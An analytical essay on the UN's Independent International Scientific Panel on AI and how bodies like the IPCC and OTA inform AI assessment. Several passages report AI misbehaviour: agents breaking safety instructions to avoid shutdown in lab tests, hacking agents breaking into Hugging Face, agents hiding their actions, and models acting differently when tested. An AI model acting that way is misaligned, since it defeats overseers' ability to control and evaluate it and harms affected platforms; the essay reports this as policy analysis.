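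Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the Group of 77, describes the bargaining over the panel in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have some link to the panel, so that they could give it administrative guidance and play a larger part in nominating experts. Rich countries "fervently opposed" any such link. Nearly everyone agreed on protecting the panel from big technology companies, and governments also wanted to protect it from the UN, whose agencies compete for AI mandates and donors' money.

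Oweke says that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution. *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, by CADE, a civil society project that followed the talks, supports his account. The June 2025 draft had fewer details about the panel and the dialogue than earlier versions, and it added that the panel's report must be "non-prescriptive".

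The Assembly adopted the result without a vote on 26 August 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, is only four pages long. It set up the panel on these terms:

- Forty members serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN.
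- The panel reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It publishes one report a year, and shorter thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary.
- It elects two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and reports to the Assembly up to twice a year.
- It stays out of military uses of AI.
- Candidates must disclose their conflicts of interest, and members must keep doing so after their appointment.

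The resolution does not describe how the panel should settle disagreements, review drafts or handle a conflict of interest once a member has disclosed it, so the members had to work out most of their procedures themselves. In the IPCC, a plenary of governments decides such matters.

### The vote of February 2026

An open call in autumn 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the UN's *FAQ* on the panel. Guterres proposed a list of 21 men and 19 women, and the Assembly had to accept or reject it as a whole.

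The United States asked for a recorded vote. Its representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The list passed by 117 votes to 2, according to the UN's summary of the meeting, with only Paraguay joining the United States. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 countries did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the list, as did Russia and China, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper.

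American opposition seems to have hardened over the winter. In August the United States let the founding resolution pass by consensus, although at the same meeting it forced a vote on an unrelated text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the UN. By February it had also left the IPCC. The AI panel's supporters answered the charge of overreach by saying that the panel cannot set or enforce rules. That is true, but the American complaint was also about the dialogue, where governments are supposed to move towards common positions on AI policy.

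Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, whose links to Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank, it saw as a potential conflict of interest. Britain voted in favour and asked the new members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. China wanted the panel to treat building countries' capacity as a core issue, which was close to what the Group of 77 had asked of the UN Centre in the 1980s.

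### Money and staff

The Assembly gave the panel no new money. It asked Guterres to support the panel "within existing resources" and invited voluntary contributions, which the UN must make public. By July 2026 the donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropic organisation. Spain also hosted the panel's first in-person meeting that April, in the lower house of its parliament in Madrid. At the opening, Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez called for AI "governed by common rules for all", according to La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez calls for a "responsible, humanist" artificial intelligence* (2026). The panel may not prescribe rules, so its host's call for them does not help it look neutral to Washington.

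The preliminary report lists 21 people in the secretariat. Nine, including the coordinator, Under-Secretary-General Amandeep Singh Gill, work for the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. According to Oweke, governments had been unwilling to leave the job to that office and wanted to draw on the UN's wider expertise. They got a mixed secretariat, which also has nine rapporteurs from other parts of the UN and three editors from the UN University. The editors answer to the panel, not the office, on the content of the reports, and the UN does not review or approve the findings.

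Funding already affects what the panel can do. When the co-chairs briefed the Assembly in June, Bengio said that meeting in person had been vital and asked governments to keep paying for it (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026).

### Writing a report in four months

At its first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the panel elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The first dialogue was four months away, so the members decided on a preliminary report and put off the full one until 2027.

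The members split into seven working groups, on AI science; its uses in other fields; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture and child safety; and management and governance. Members chose their own groups and could attend any other group's meetings and read its drafts. At the Madrid meeting they added a small editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to make urgent decisions each week. They held more than 60 online meetings in all.

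Ressa told the Assembly that differences between nations had not been the hardest part, and that members from every region had agreed on the great majority of issues. But she warned that consensus among 40 people pulls a text towards the centre, and said governments would receive "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Her warning explains the report's limits better than its own disclaimer, under which members broadly agree with the findings but need not endorse every point. Bengio's other report is not under this pressure, because he can keep a contested finding in and record the objection.

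The panel published the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) report on 1 July. Its central concern is that AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone's capacity to measure or control them:

- **Control.** No method can guarantee that AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision, will follow their instructions. In laboratory tests some have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.
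- **Concentration.** The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. Most countries depend on systems they cannot build or inspect.
- **Unequal benefits.** More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but it works poorly in most languages. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people in Eritrea and Ethiopia speak, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".
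- **Governance.** More than 40 types of instrument exist for governing AI, from laws to voluntary codes, and hardly anyone has measured whether they work.

Policymakers therefore face what the panel calls an "evidence dilemma", because acting now may mean relying on weak evidence and waiting may mean acting too late. The International AI Safety Report used the same phrase in 2025, and the two reports overlap a good deal on loss of control and the weakness of safety tests. Since Bengio led both, their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate groups would be. The UN report has more on development, language, children and human rights.

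The panel also acknowledged that it could not settle some of the questions governments most want answered. It found no clear answer on whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies or how it will affect employment. It reported that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop biological agents, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

Governments had five days to read the preliminary report before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July alongside a larger AI summit that the UN's telecommunications agency runs. Estonia and El Salvador co-chaired the Dialogue. The resolution required it to produce only a summary by the co-chairs, which commits nobody, so no decision depended on the report.

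### The brief on the Hugging Face breach

That same month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The panel devoted its first thematic brief to the breach and released it on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York.

In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for the brief, Bengio said researchers had long warned that three conditions could together lead to a loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. In this case, he said, all three had occurred in a real system. The panel's first explanation was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break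 safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not consider the uncertainty reassuring.

Two months from incident to assessment is very quick compared with the older bodies, even with the IPCC's technical papers. That speed meant less checking. The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version", and Oweke had pointed out in June that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. The panel reviews existing evidence and has no power to investigate, so a brief on an incident inside a company can be only as good as what the company and outside investigators have disclosed.

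### Is the panel independent enough?

Oweke doubted whether governments could protect the panel from the industry, since four of its 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies. In September, a British newspaper reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose products it assesses (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*).

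To protect the panel's independence, the UN has members serve as individuals, disclose their interests and promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. These rules are reasonable but incomplete. The resolution requires the UN to publish the panel's donations but has no requirement to publish members' interests. By comparison, the declarations of members of the ozone treaty's technology panel are published.

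The panel's September brief criticised how developers train their agents and used OpenAI as the example, so its published work does not appear to favour AI companies. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, would not find this reassuring, because he thinks dramatic warnings about AI's power work as free advertising for the firms that sell it.

His main complaint is about the definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD defined AI as pursuing "human-defined objectives", but later official definitions dropped that phrase. The panel describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" without mentioning the people who design them or set their goals. He fears laws based on this wording will make it harder to hold developers responsible.

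He is right about the wording, and official texts do copy definitions from one another. But he also quotes the panel's finding that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm, which he thinks the rest of the report undermines. A legislator who read only the definition could miss the developers' role, but not after reading the sections on concentration and human rights. His argument would be stronger if he could cite a law that had copied the panel's definition, but two weeks after publication it was too early for that.

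### Bodies tied to a regulator or a laboratory

The European Union's scientific panel has a more specific job. Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026) reported on 1 June that the panel's 60 experts would advise on general-purpose models, including their systemic risks, classification and testing. Under the EU's AI Act, the panel can also formally alert the Commission's AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union. The office has legal powers over the companies that make these models, so it can act on the panel's advice. No other international group of scientists assessing AI for governments has as direct a route to a regulator, though the panel's influence is limited to companies that sell in Europe.

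National bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute run their own tests on AI models and publish some of the results. They work more like laboratories than assessment bodies, and they supply much of the evidence that the international reports review.

### Britain's plans for 2027

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham promoted global AI rules in a speech to the UN in September 2026, alongside a defence partnership on AI with the United States. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) noted that President Trump rejects such rules.

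On 30 November UK Prime Minister Burnham warned that AI able to improve itself "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He wants G20 members to sign a Manchester Compact covering people's ability to intervene in AI systems, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) explained that the UK government will seek this agreement before it introduces an AI law at home, although Parliament is pressing for stronger domestic oversight.

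The compact would be a political agreement, not an assessment body, but it could give the existing bodies a deadline, which they lack. Negotiators would need technical answers by a set date to define an incident or an independent check. If companies then had to disclose incidents, assessors would have better evidence than they had for the Hugging Face brief.

Agreement will be hard to reach. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a very tight timetable as obstacles. Its headline calls the project a "coalition of the willing". Such a coalition would suit Britain if the whole G20 cannot agree, but without the United States and China it would leave out the countries whose companies develop almost all the leading models.

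The first full annual report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is due for the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. This time the co-chairs of the dialogue must consult governments and try to agree "common understandings" on the priorities for governing AI internationally. Those will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when governments can also decide whether the panel should continue.

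## Which lessons carry over to AI, and which do not?

When governments review the Global Digital Compact in 2027, they can keep the UN AI Panel, change how it works or end it. Researchers proposed designs for such a body well before the UN created one. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described a "Commission on Frontier AI" that would bring experts together to agree on the possible benefits and harms of advanced AI and how to manage the risks. It took the IPCC, the biodiversity panel and the ozone treaty's science panel as models. Yoshua Bengio was one of the eleven researchers who wrote it. Three others worked for Google DeepMind and one for OpenAI, companies whose products the commission would have assessed.

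### Who should control the text?

Ho and colleagues wanted a "clear buffer" between the experts and the policymakers. They added that the commission could copy the IPCC's line-by-line approval if legitimacy mattered most, but warned that researchers on AI risk lack the established discipline that climate scientists had behind them when governments pressed for changes.

Government delegates to the IPCC have mostly left the physical science alone and fought over responsibility and money. AI has less settled science, and some of the most important findings are about which countries and companies hold power. Line-by-line approval would therefore probably remove more from an AI report than it has from the climate reports. It would also take time, and in Nairobi in 2025 it produced no summary.

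When experts control the text, governments can ignore it because they never accepted it. The ozone treaty's technology panel has the best compromise among the older bodies. Governments nominate its members and set its questions but do not alter its findings. Nothing about AI prevents governments from copying this arrangement.

The UN AI Panel's members control its text, but governments have no clear procedure for putting a question to them. Oweke, the former Group of 77 negotiator, warned in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations that isolating scientists completely from governments can make their findings irrelevant to policy. Rich countries opposed any formal channel because they feared political influence. The ozone panel's record suggests that rich countries could have let governments ask questions without letting them edit the answers.

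Experts can also weaken a text without government pressure. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, notes a long-standing criticism of the IPCC, that authors who need to agree tend to focus on expected outcomes with numbers attached and play down extreme ones. AI experts also disagree most about extreme outcomes. The older bodies had simple remedies. The ozone technology panel records minority views, and OTA never asked its advisory panels to agree. When its members' estimates differ, the UN AI Panel could publish the range, which would give governments more information than a sentence that all 40 members can accept.

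### Broad remit, narrow questions

The UN AI Panel's remit runs from AI science to child safety, while the International AI Safety Report deals only with general-purpose AI and its risks. In the earlier cases, the breadth of the question mattered more than the breadth of the remit. OTA could study almost anything, but its most useful reports answered specific questions, such as whether lie detectors work. The farming assessment had a single subject but asked the broad question of how to reduce hunger and poverty.

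A narrow remit would also reduce support for the UN panel. Many developing countries want to know whether AI will work in their languages and how it will affect their economies, and a panel that studied only the dangers of the most advanced models would have little to tell them. Ho and colleagues recognised a related trade-off, that broad representation could make it harder for experts to agree on anything meaningful. The panel can keep its broad remit and still ask narrow questions.

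Bommasani suggests two questions of this kind. One is which tests of AI models are valid and reliable enough for regulators to use, and what they cost to run. The other is how a law should decide which models it covers. Many laws and proposals use the amount of computing used in training, which some researchers defend and others consider a poor guide to risk. He treats how much cost companies should bear as a political question. The scientists who proposed limits on warming in 1987 were less careful to separate technical questions from political ones, and critics attacked them for it.

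*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals for AI treaties, includes a suggestion from a researcher named Righetti about how to design safety tests. He pointed out that a model that fails a biology test is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions doesn't show that it could help a novice make a weapon. He recommended starting from the evidence that would persuade policymakers to halt development, then designing a test to produce it, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. A panel could usefully specify such a trial, but it would need a laboratory to run it.

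### How long can a study take?

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

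At one doubling every 3.6 months, the length of tasks that models can do would double five times during a typical OTA study, which took about 18 months. If models could do one-hour tasks when OTA's staff started work, they could do 32-hour tasks by the time the report came out.

| Study | Months | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN AI Panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach | 2 | 0.6 | 1.5-fold |
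| UN AI Panel's preliminary report | 4 | 1.1 | 2.2-fold |
| A yearly report | 12 | 3.3 | 10-fold |
| Typical OTA study | 18 | 5 | 32-fold |
| IPCC's first report | 21 | 5.8 | 57-fold |

The two months for the brief are counted from July, when the breach of the AI platform ended. *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (Global Issues, 2026), a UN News article, dates the breach to between May and July, so counting from its start would give about four months. By comparison, carbon dioxide in the air rose by about 1 per cent while the IPCC wrote its first report. The IPCC now takes six or seven years over each full assessment. If the trend held for six years, there would be 20 doublings, or about a million-fold increase, but the trend shouldn't be trusted over such a long period.

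These figures are sensitive to small errors. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. That is reassuring about the trend, but a 10 per cent error in the doubling time would turn the 32-fold growth over 18 months into anything from 23-fold to 47-fold. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a consistent error in the human times as large as the normal variation between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

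Being able to complete tasks 32 times longer also does not make a model 32 times better. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The more serious objection is that the tasks are unlike real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates derived from METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times the horizon OpenAI had measured and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted. METR also found models weaker at judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows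 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

Some parts of AI change much faster than others, and assessors can plan for this. A statement about what the best model can do goes out of date in months, but findings about who owns the computing power or whether companies report accidents should last longer.

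Among the older studies, Ashton Carter's 1984 paper on missile defence came closest to this problem. The weapons he assessed did not yet exist, so he relied on features that any such system would share. Assessors of AI can similarly explain which safeguards would stop working if models gained a particular ability, so that readers can check later whether models have gained it. The method has limits, though, and Carter's paper was much less useful on an imperfect defence than on a perfect one.

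His paper also shows that rushing is risky. OTA skipped most of its usual checks on it, and the argument that followed damaged the office. The UN AI Panel took a similar risk when it released its September brief unedited.

The IPCC produced technical papers quickly without skipping the checks, because staff prepared them in about six months from text that governments had already approved. The UN AI Panel could similarly settle definitions, methods and background in its yearly report, have outsiders review the report thoroughly, and then apply it to new events in short briefs. The briefs are close to essential because the length of tasks AI can complete is growing tenfold between yearly reports.

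### Tying the work to a decision

The ozone panels had a great advantage because governments must consult them before each scheduled review of the treaty's limits. AI has no such treaty, but the proposed ones would create much the same need for expert advice.

Most of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would impose stricter rules on any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing. The suggested thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold difference. Governments would have to keep revising them, because developers learn to train equally good models with less computing. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing needed for a given performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, if a model took 10²⁵ operations to train at the start of an 18-month study, an equally good one would take fewer than 2 × 10²⁴ by the end and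 fall below a 10²⁵ threshold.

One proposal would have governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, and two other researchers suggested revising it every couple of months. A panel with that job would know what question it had to answer, by when and for whom, as the ozone experts did.

The EU comes closest to this today. Its AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify the models that may pose the greatest risks, and the AI Office can change that threshold, so the EU's scientific panel has a regulator to advise. The UN AI Panel has no such regulator, only the Global Dialogue in May 2027, where governments will look for common understandings but don't have to decide anything binding.

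The test-ban seismologists show why assessors should start detailed work before a treaty negotiation begins. They prepared for 18 years before talks opened in 1994, and by then they had a tested design ready. An AI panel could similarly work out how to measure dangerous abilities, or how to check that a company has stayed under a threshold, before any government needs the answer. But the seismologists could build on what they had learned in the 1970s, while a test written for today's AI models may be useless in two years, so somebody would have to keep paying to update it.

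### Who should pay?

The UN AI Panel depends on voluntary contributions, as did much of the UN Centre's technology assessment work. The Centre's history suggests that such pledges can quickly stop coming. Many of the private donors interested in AI also have links to the industry. Ahmed reported in September that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after his investigation of the panel's ties to such donors. These ties give a government an easy reason to dismiss a finding it dislikes, even though they do not show that a donor changed the finding.

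Having only disinterested governments fund the panel would solve just part of the problem. Oweke points out that industry pays for much AI research, which favours commercial uses over effects on society. A panel that reviews existing research will inherit this imbalance. Ho and colleagues suggested that their commission could draw attention to neglected subjects by holding workshops and publishing research agendas. That would cost little, but it would help only if somebody then paid for the research.

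OTA had a single funder, which ended it in one budget. The IPCC lost the United States, long one of its main funders, but still agreed a budget for 2027 because it had many members. An AI panel would therefore be safest if many governments each paid a fixed share of its budget. The UN's regular budget works this way, but the United States is its largest contributor and opposes the panel. The best funding the panel can get for now is probably multi-year commitments from a group of governments, with a cap on any one donor's share. The panel could also publish its members' declarations of interest at almost no cost, as the ozone treaty's technology panel does.

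### When the leading AI state stays out

The United States has about three quarters of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, and it voted against appointing the UN AI Panel. Bommasani had already suggested in 2025 that the panel might be in jeopardy after President Trump's remarks at the UN that September.

Ho and colleagues thought that small groups of leading AI states, or of like-minded ones, might have to deal with urgent risks before a wider body could, but warned that such groups can make it harder to bring in other countries later. Both points are right, but they help little here. A small group of the leading AI states would have to consist of the United States and China, and a group without them could assess the technology but not do much about it. China never joined the Global Partnership on AI, a group of like-minded states formed in 2020.

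A panel of individuals has some advantages when a government stays away. American scientists can still take part in the IPCC's reports, and American experts can serve on the UN AI Panel. Four of the UN panel's members work mainly for large American technology companies, so it has contact with the industry even if the American government will not deal with it. The European Union can also demand information from American companies that sell in Europe, whatever the American government thinks of international assessment.

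American policy on these bodies has also changed several times since 2019. This gives the panel a reason to keep going and to stay neutral on how strictly to regulate, so that a later administration could join without embarrassment. But none of the older bodies had much influence without at least some American support, so the panel should not expect to have much without it either.

### What if companies keep the evidence?

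Climate scientists could measure the atmosphere without anyone's permission, but much of what governments most want to know about AI is held by a few companies.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic gave METR extensive access but kept the right to remove non-public information. METR reports that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions freely and tell readers which of them depended on missing evidence. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are taking on trust, but they cannot check the conclusions that rest on the redacted evidence.

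The ozone treaty's technology panel is the closest precedent, because its engineers knew things that governments did not. But a binding cut in CFCs gave them a reason to share what they knew, and Parson found that even then they held back when a judgment could decide whether particular firms succeeded. AI companies face no comparable international limit, and they compete on what they know about their models' abilities.

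So the ozone model should work better for some kinds of evidence than for others. Companies may be willing to compare methods of monitoring AI agents, because an accident at one damages the reputation of all. They are much less likely to volunteer what an unreleased model can do. To learn that, governments would need to require disclosure by law, or appoint inspectors who can see confidential material and publish only their conclusions, as the IAEA does in civil nuclear plants. The EU has started to require disclosure, and METR's study resembles an inspection done at the company's invitation.

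### No equivalent of carbon dioxide

Climate negotiators could start from one agreed quantity, the concentration of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. The best-known candidate for a similar measure in AI is the time horizon, but researchers disagree over what it means.

The lack of a measure extends beyond one disputed chart. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, concluded that there is no consensus on the best way to estimate AI's risks, even though the EU's code of practice tells developers to use "state of the art" methods. Nuclear engineers can list the ways a plant may fail and give each a probability, a method that dates from a 1975 American study of reactor safety. No such list exists for an AI system that does thousands of different things in unpredictable settings. Britain's AI Security Institute has acknowledged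 that its tests cannot certify a system as safe, according to Scholefield and colleagues.

The seismologists faced a similar gap, because Soviet and American experts had disagreed widely about how many earthquakes would look like nuclear tests. The Group of Scientific Experts later made progress by building a network and trying it out on natural earthquakes, which both sides could study without revealing military secrets.

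AI has a rough equivalent in models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Laboratories in Washington, Beijing and Nairobi could all run the same test on the same published model and compare results, without any company having to reveal anything. This would help governments agree on which tests are reliable, but it would not show how dangerous the best models are, because companies do not publish those models' weights. Some AI models can also tell when someone is testing them and may then behave differently, a problem seismologists do not have with earthquakes. Such exercises would go beyond what an assessment body normally does, so national laboratories would have to run them.

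Governments can still act without a measure as good as the one for climate. In 1990 the IPCC's scientists could not yet show that people had caused any warming, but governments agreed a climate treaty two years later.

### Rivals in the same room

Governments that distrust each other have assessed a technology together before. This worked for the seismologists, whose question threatened neither superpower's interests, but much less well for the nuclear fuel cycle evaluation, which had to judge its own members' energy programmes.

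For AI, this suggests starting with failures that neither the United States nor China wants. Both countries' companies are building agents that act with little supervision, and neither government gains if those agents ignore instructions. Ho and colleagues thought that the major powers could share an interest in the safety of advanced systems. But a comparison of the two countries' AI industries would probably turn out as the fuel cycle evaluation did.

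The comparison with seismology has limits. A good test of what an AI model can do also shows its developer what to improve, so sharing test methods may help a competitor in a way that sharing earthquake data did not. The seismologists' group included both superpowers from the start, while the United States currently rejects the UN AI Panel. The seismologists also had two decades to work, and much of their success came after relations between their governments improved.

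### Does AI need a panel of this kind?

American officials oppose a UN panel on AI as overreach. Other critics want scientists to advise governments but doubt that this kind of body is the best way to do it.

Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford University, distinguishes between producing evidence, synthesizing it, and reaching agreement on what it means. In 2025 he thought that the International AI Safety Report synthesized evidence well but that nobody was working to reach agreement on what it meant. He proposed giving that job to NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, which had more than 16,000 in-person attendees in 2024. The conference could set up a permanent working group, invite papers aimed at settling disputed questions, and hold debates, surveying attendees before and after.

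He expected people to object that AI researchers disagree too much, since some predict that AI will soon replace human labour entirely and others that it will be an important but normal technology. He replied that climate scientists had also disagreed fiercely, and reached consensus through the IPCC only after long effort. But the main estimate of how much the planet would warm had hardly changed between 1979 and 1985, before the IPCC existed, so climate scientists started with more agreement than AI researchers have now. His stronger reply is that people who disagree about where AI is heading can still agree on how to measure it and on what evidence would settle the argument.

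A conference would be good at judging tests, but it would share the AGGG's main weakness, since no government would have asked for its conclusions. Bommasani acknowledges that industry is heavily involved in NeurIPS through attendees, leaders and funding, though he thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this. The conference would probably be most useful supplying its conclusions to bodies like the UN AI Panel, which has a mandate from governments but only 40 members.

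Ho and colleagues thought that the commission they proposed might fail to build consensus if it had broad political representation, and that the speed of AI might call for looser panels with less official authority. Governments have since created both kinds, the UN AI Panel and the International AI Safety Report. Bommasani worries that parallel efforts can fragment a consensus, but one can continue if the other loses its funding or sponsor. Agreement between the two would carry more weight if they had different chairs, since Bengio now has a leading role in both.

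Governments may also use a panel as a reason to wait. In 1986 some American officials backed the plan for an intergovernmental climate panel because they wanted to delay action, and on METR's trend, delay matters far more in AI than it did in climate policy. Miotti and Wasil, whom Scholefield and colleagues discuss, would require developers to give positive evidence that a model is safe, so that regulators would not need to prove it is dangerous. Governments would then not have to wait for a scientific consensus on the risks. They would still need somebody to judge whether a company's evidence was good enough, and Jackson and colleagues found that experts have not yet agreed how to do that.
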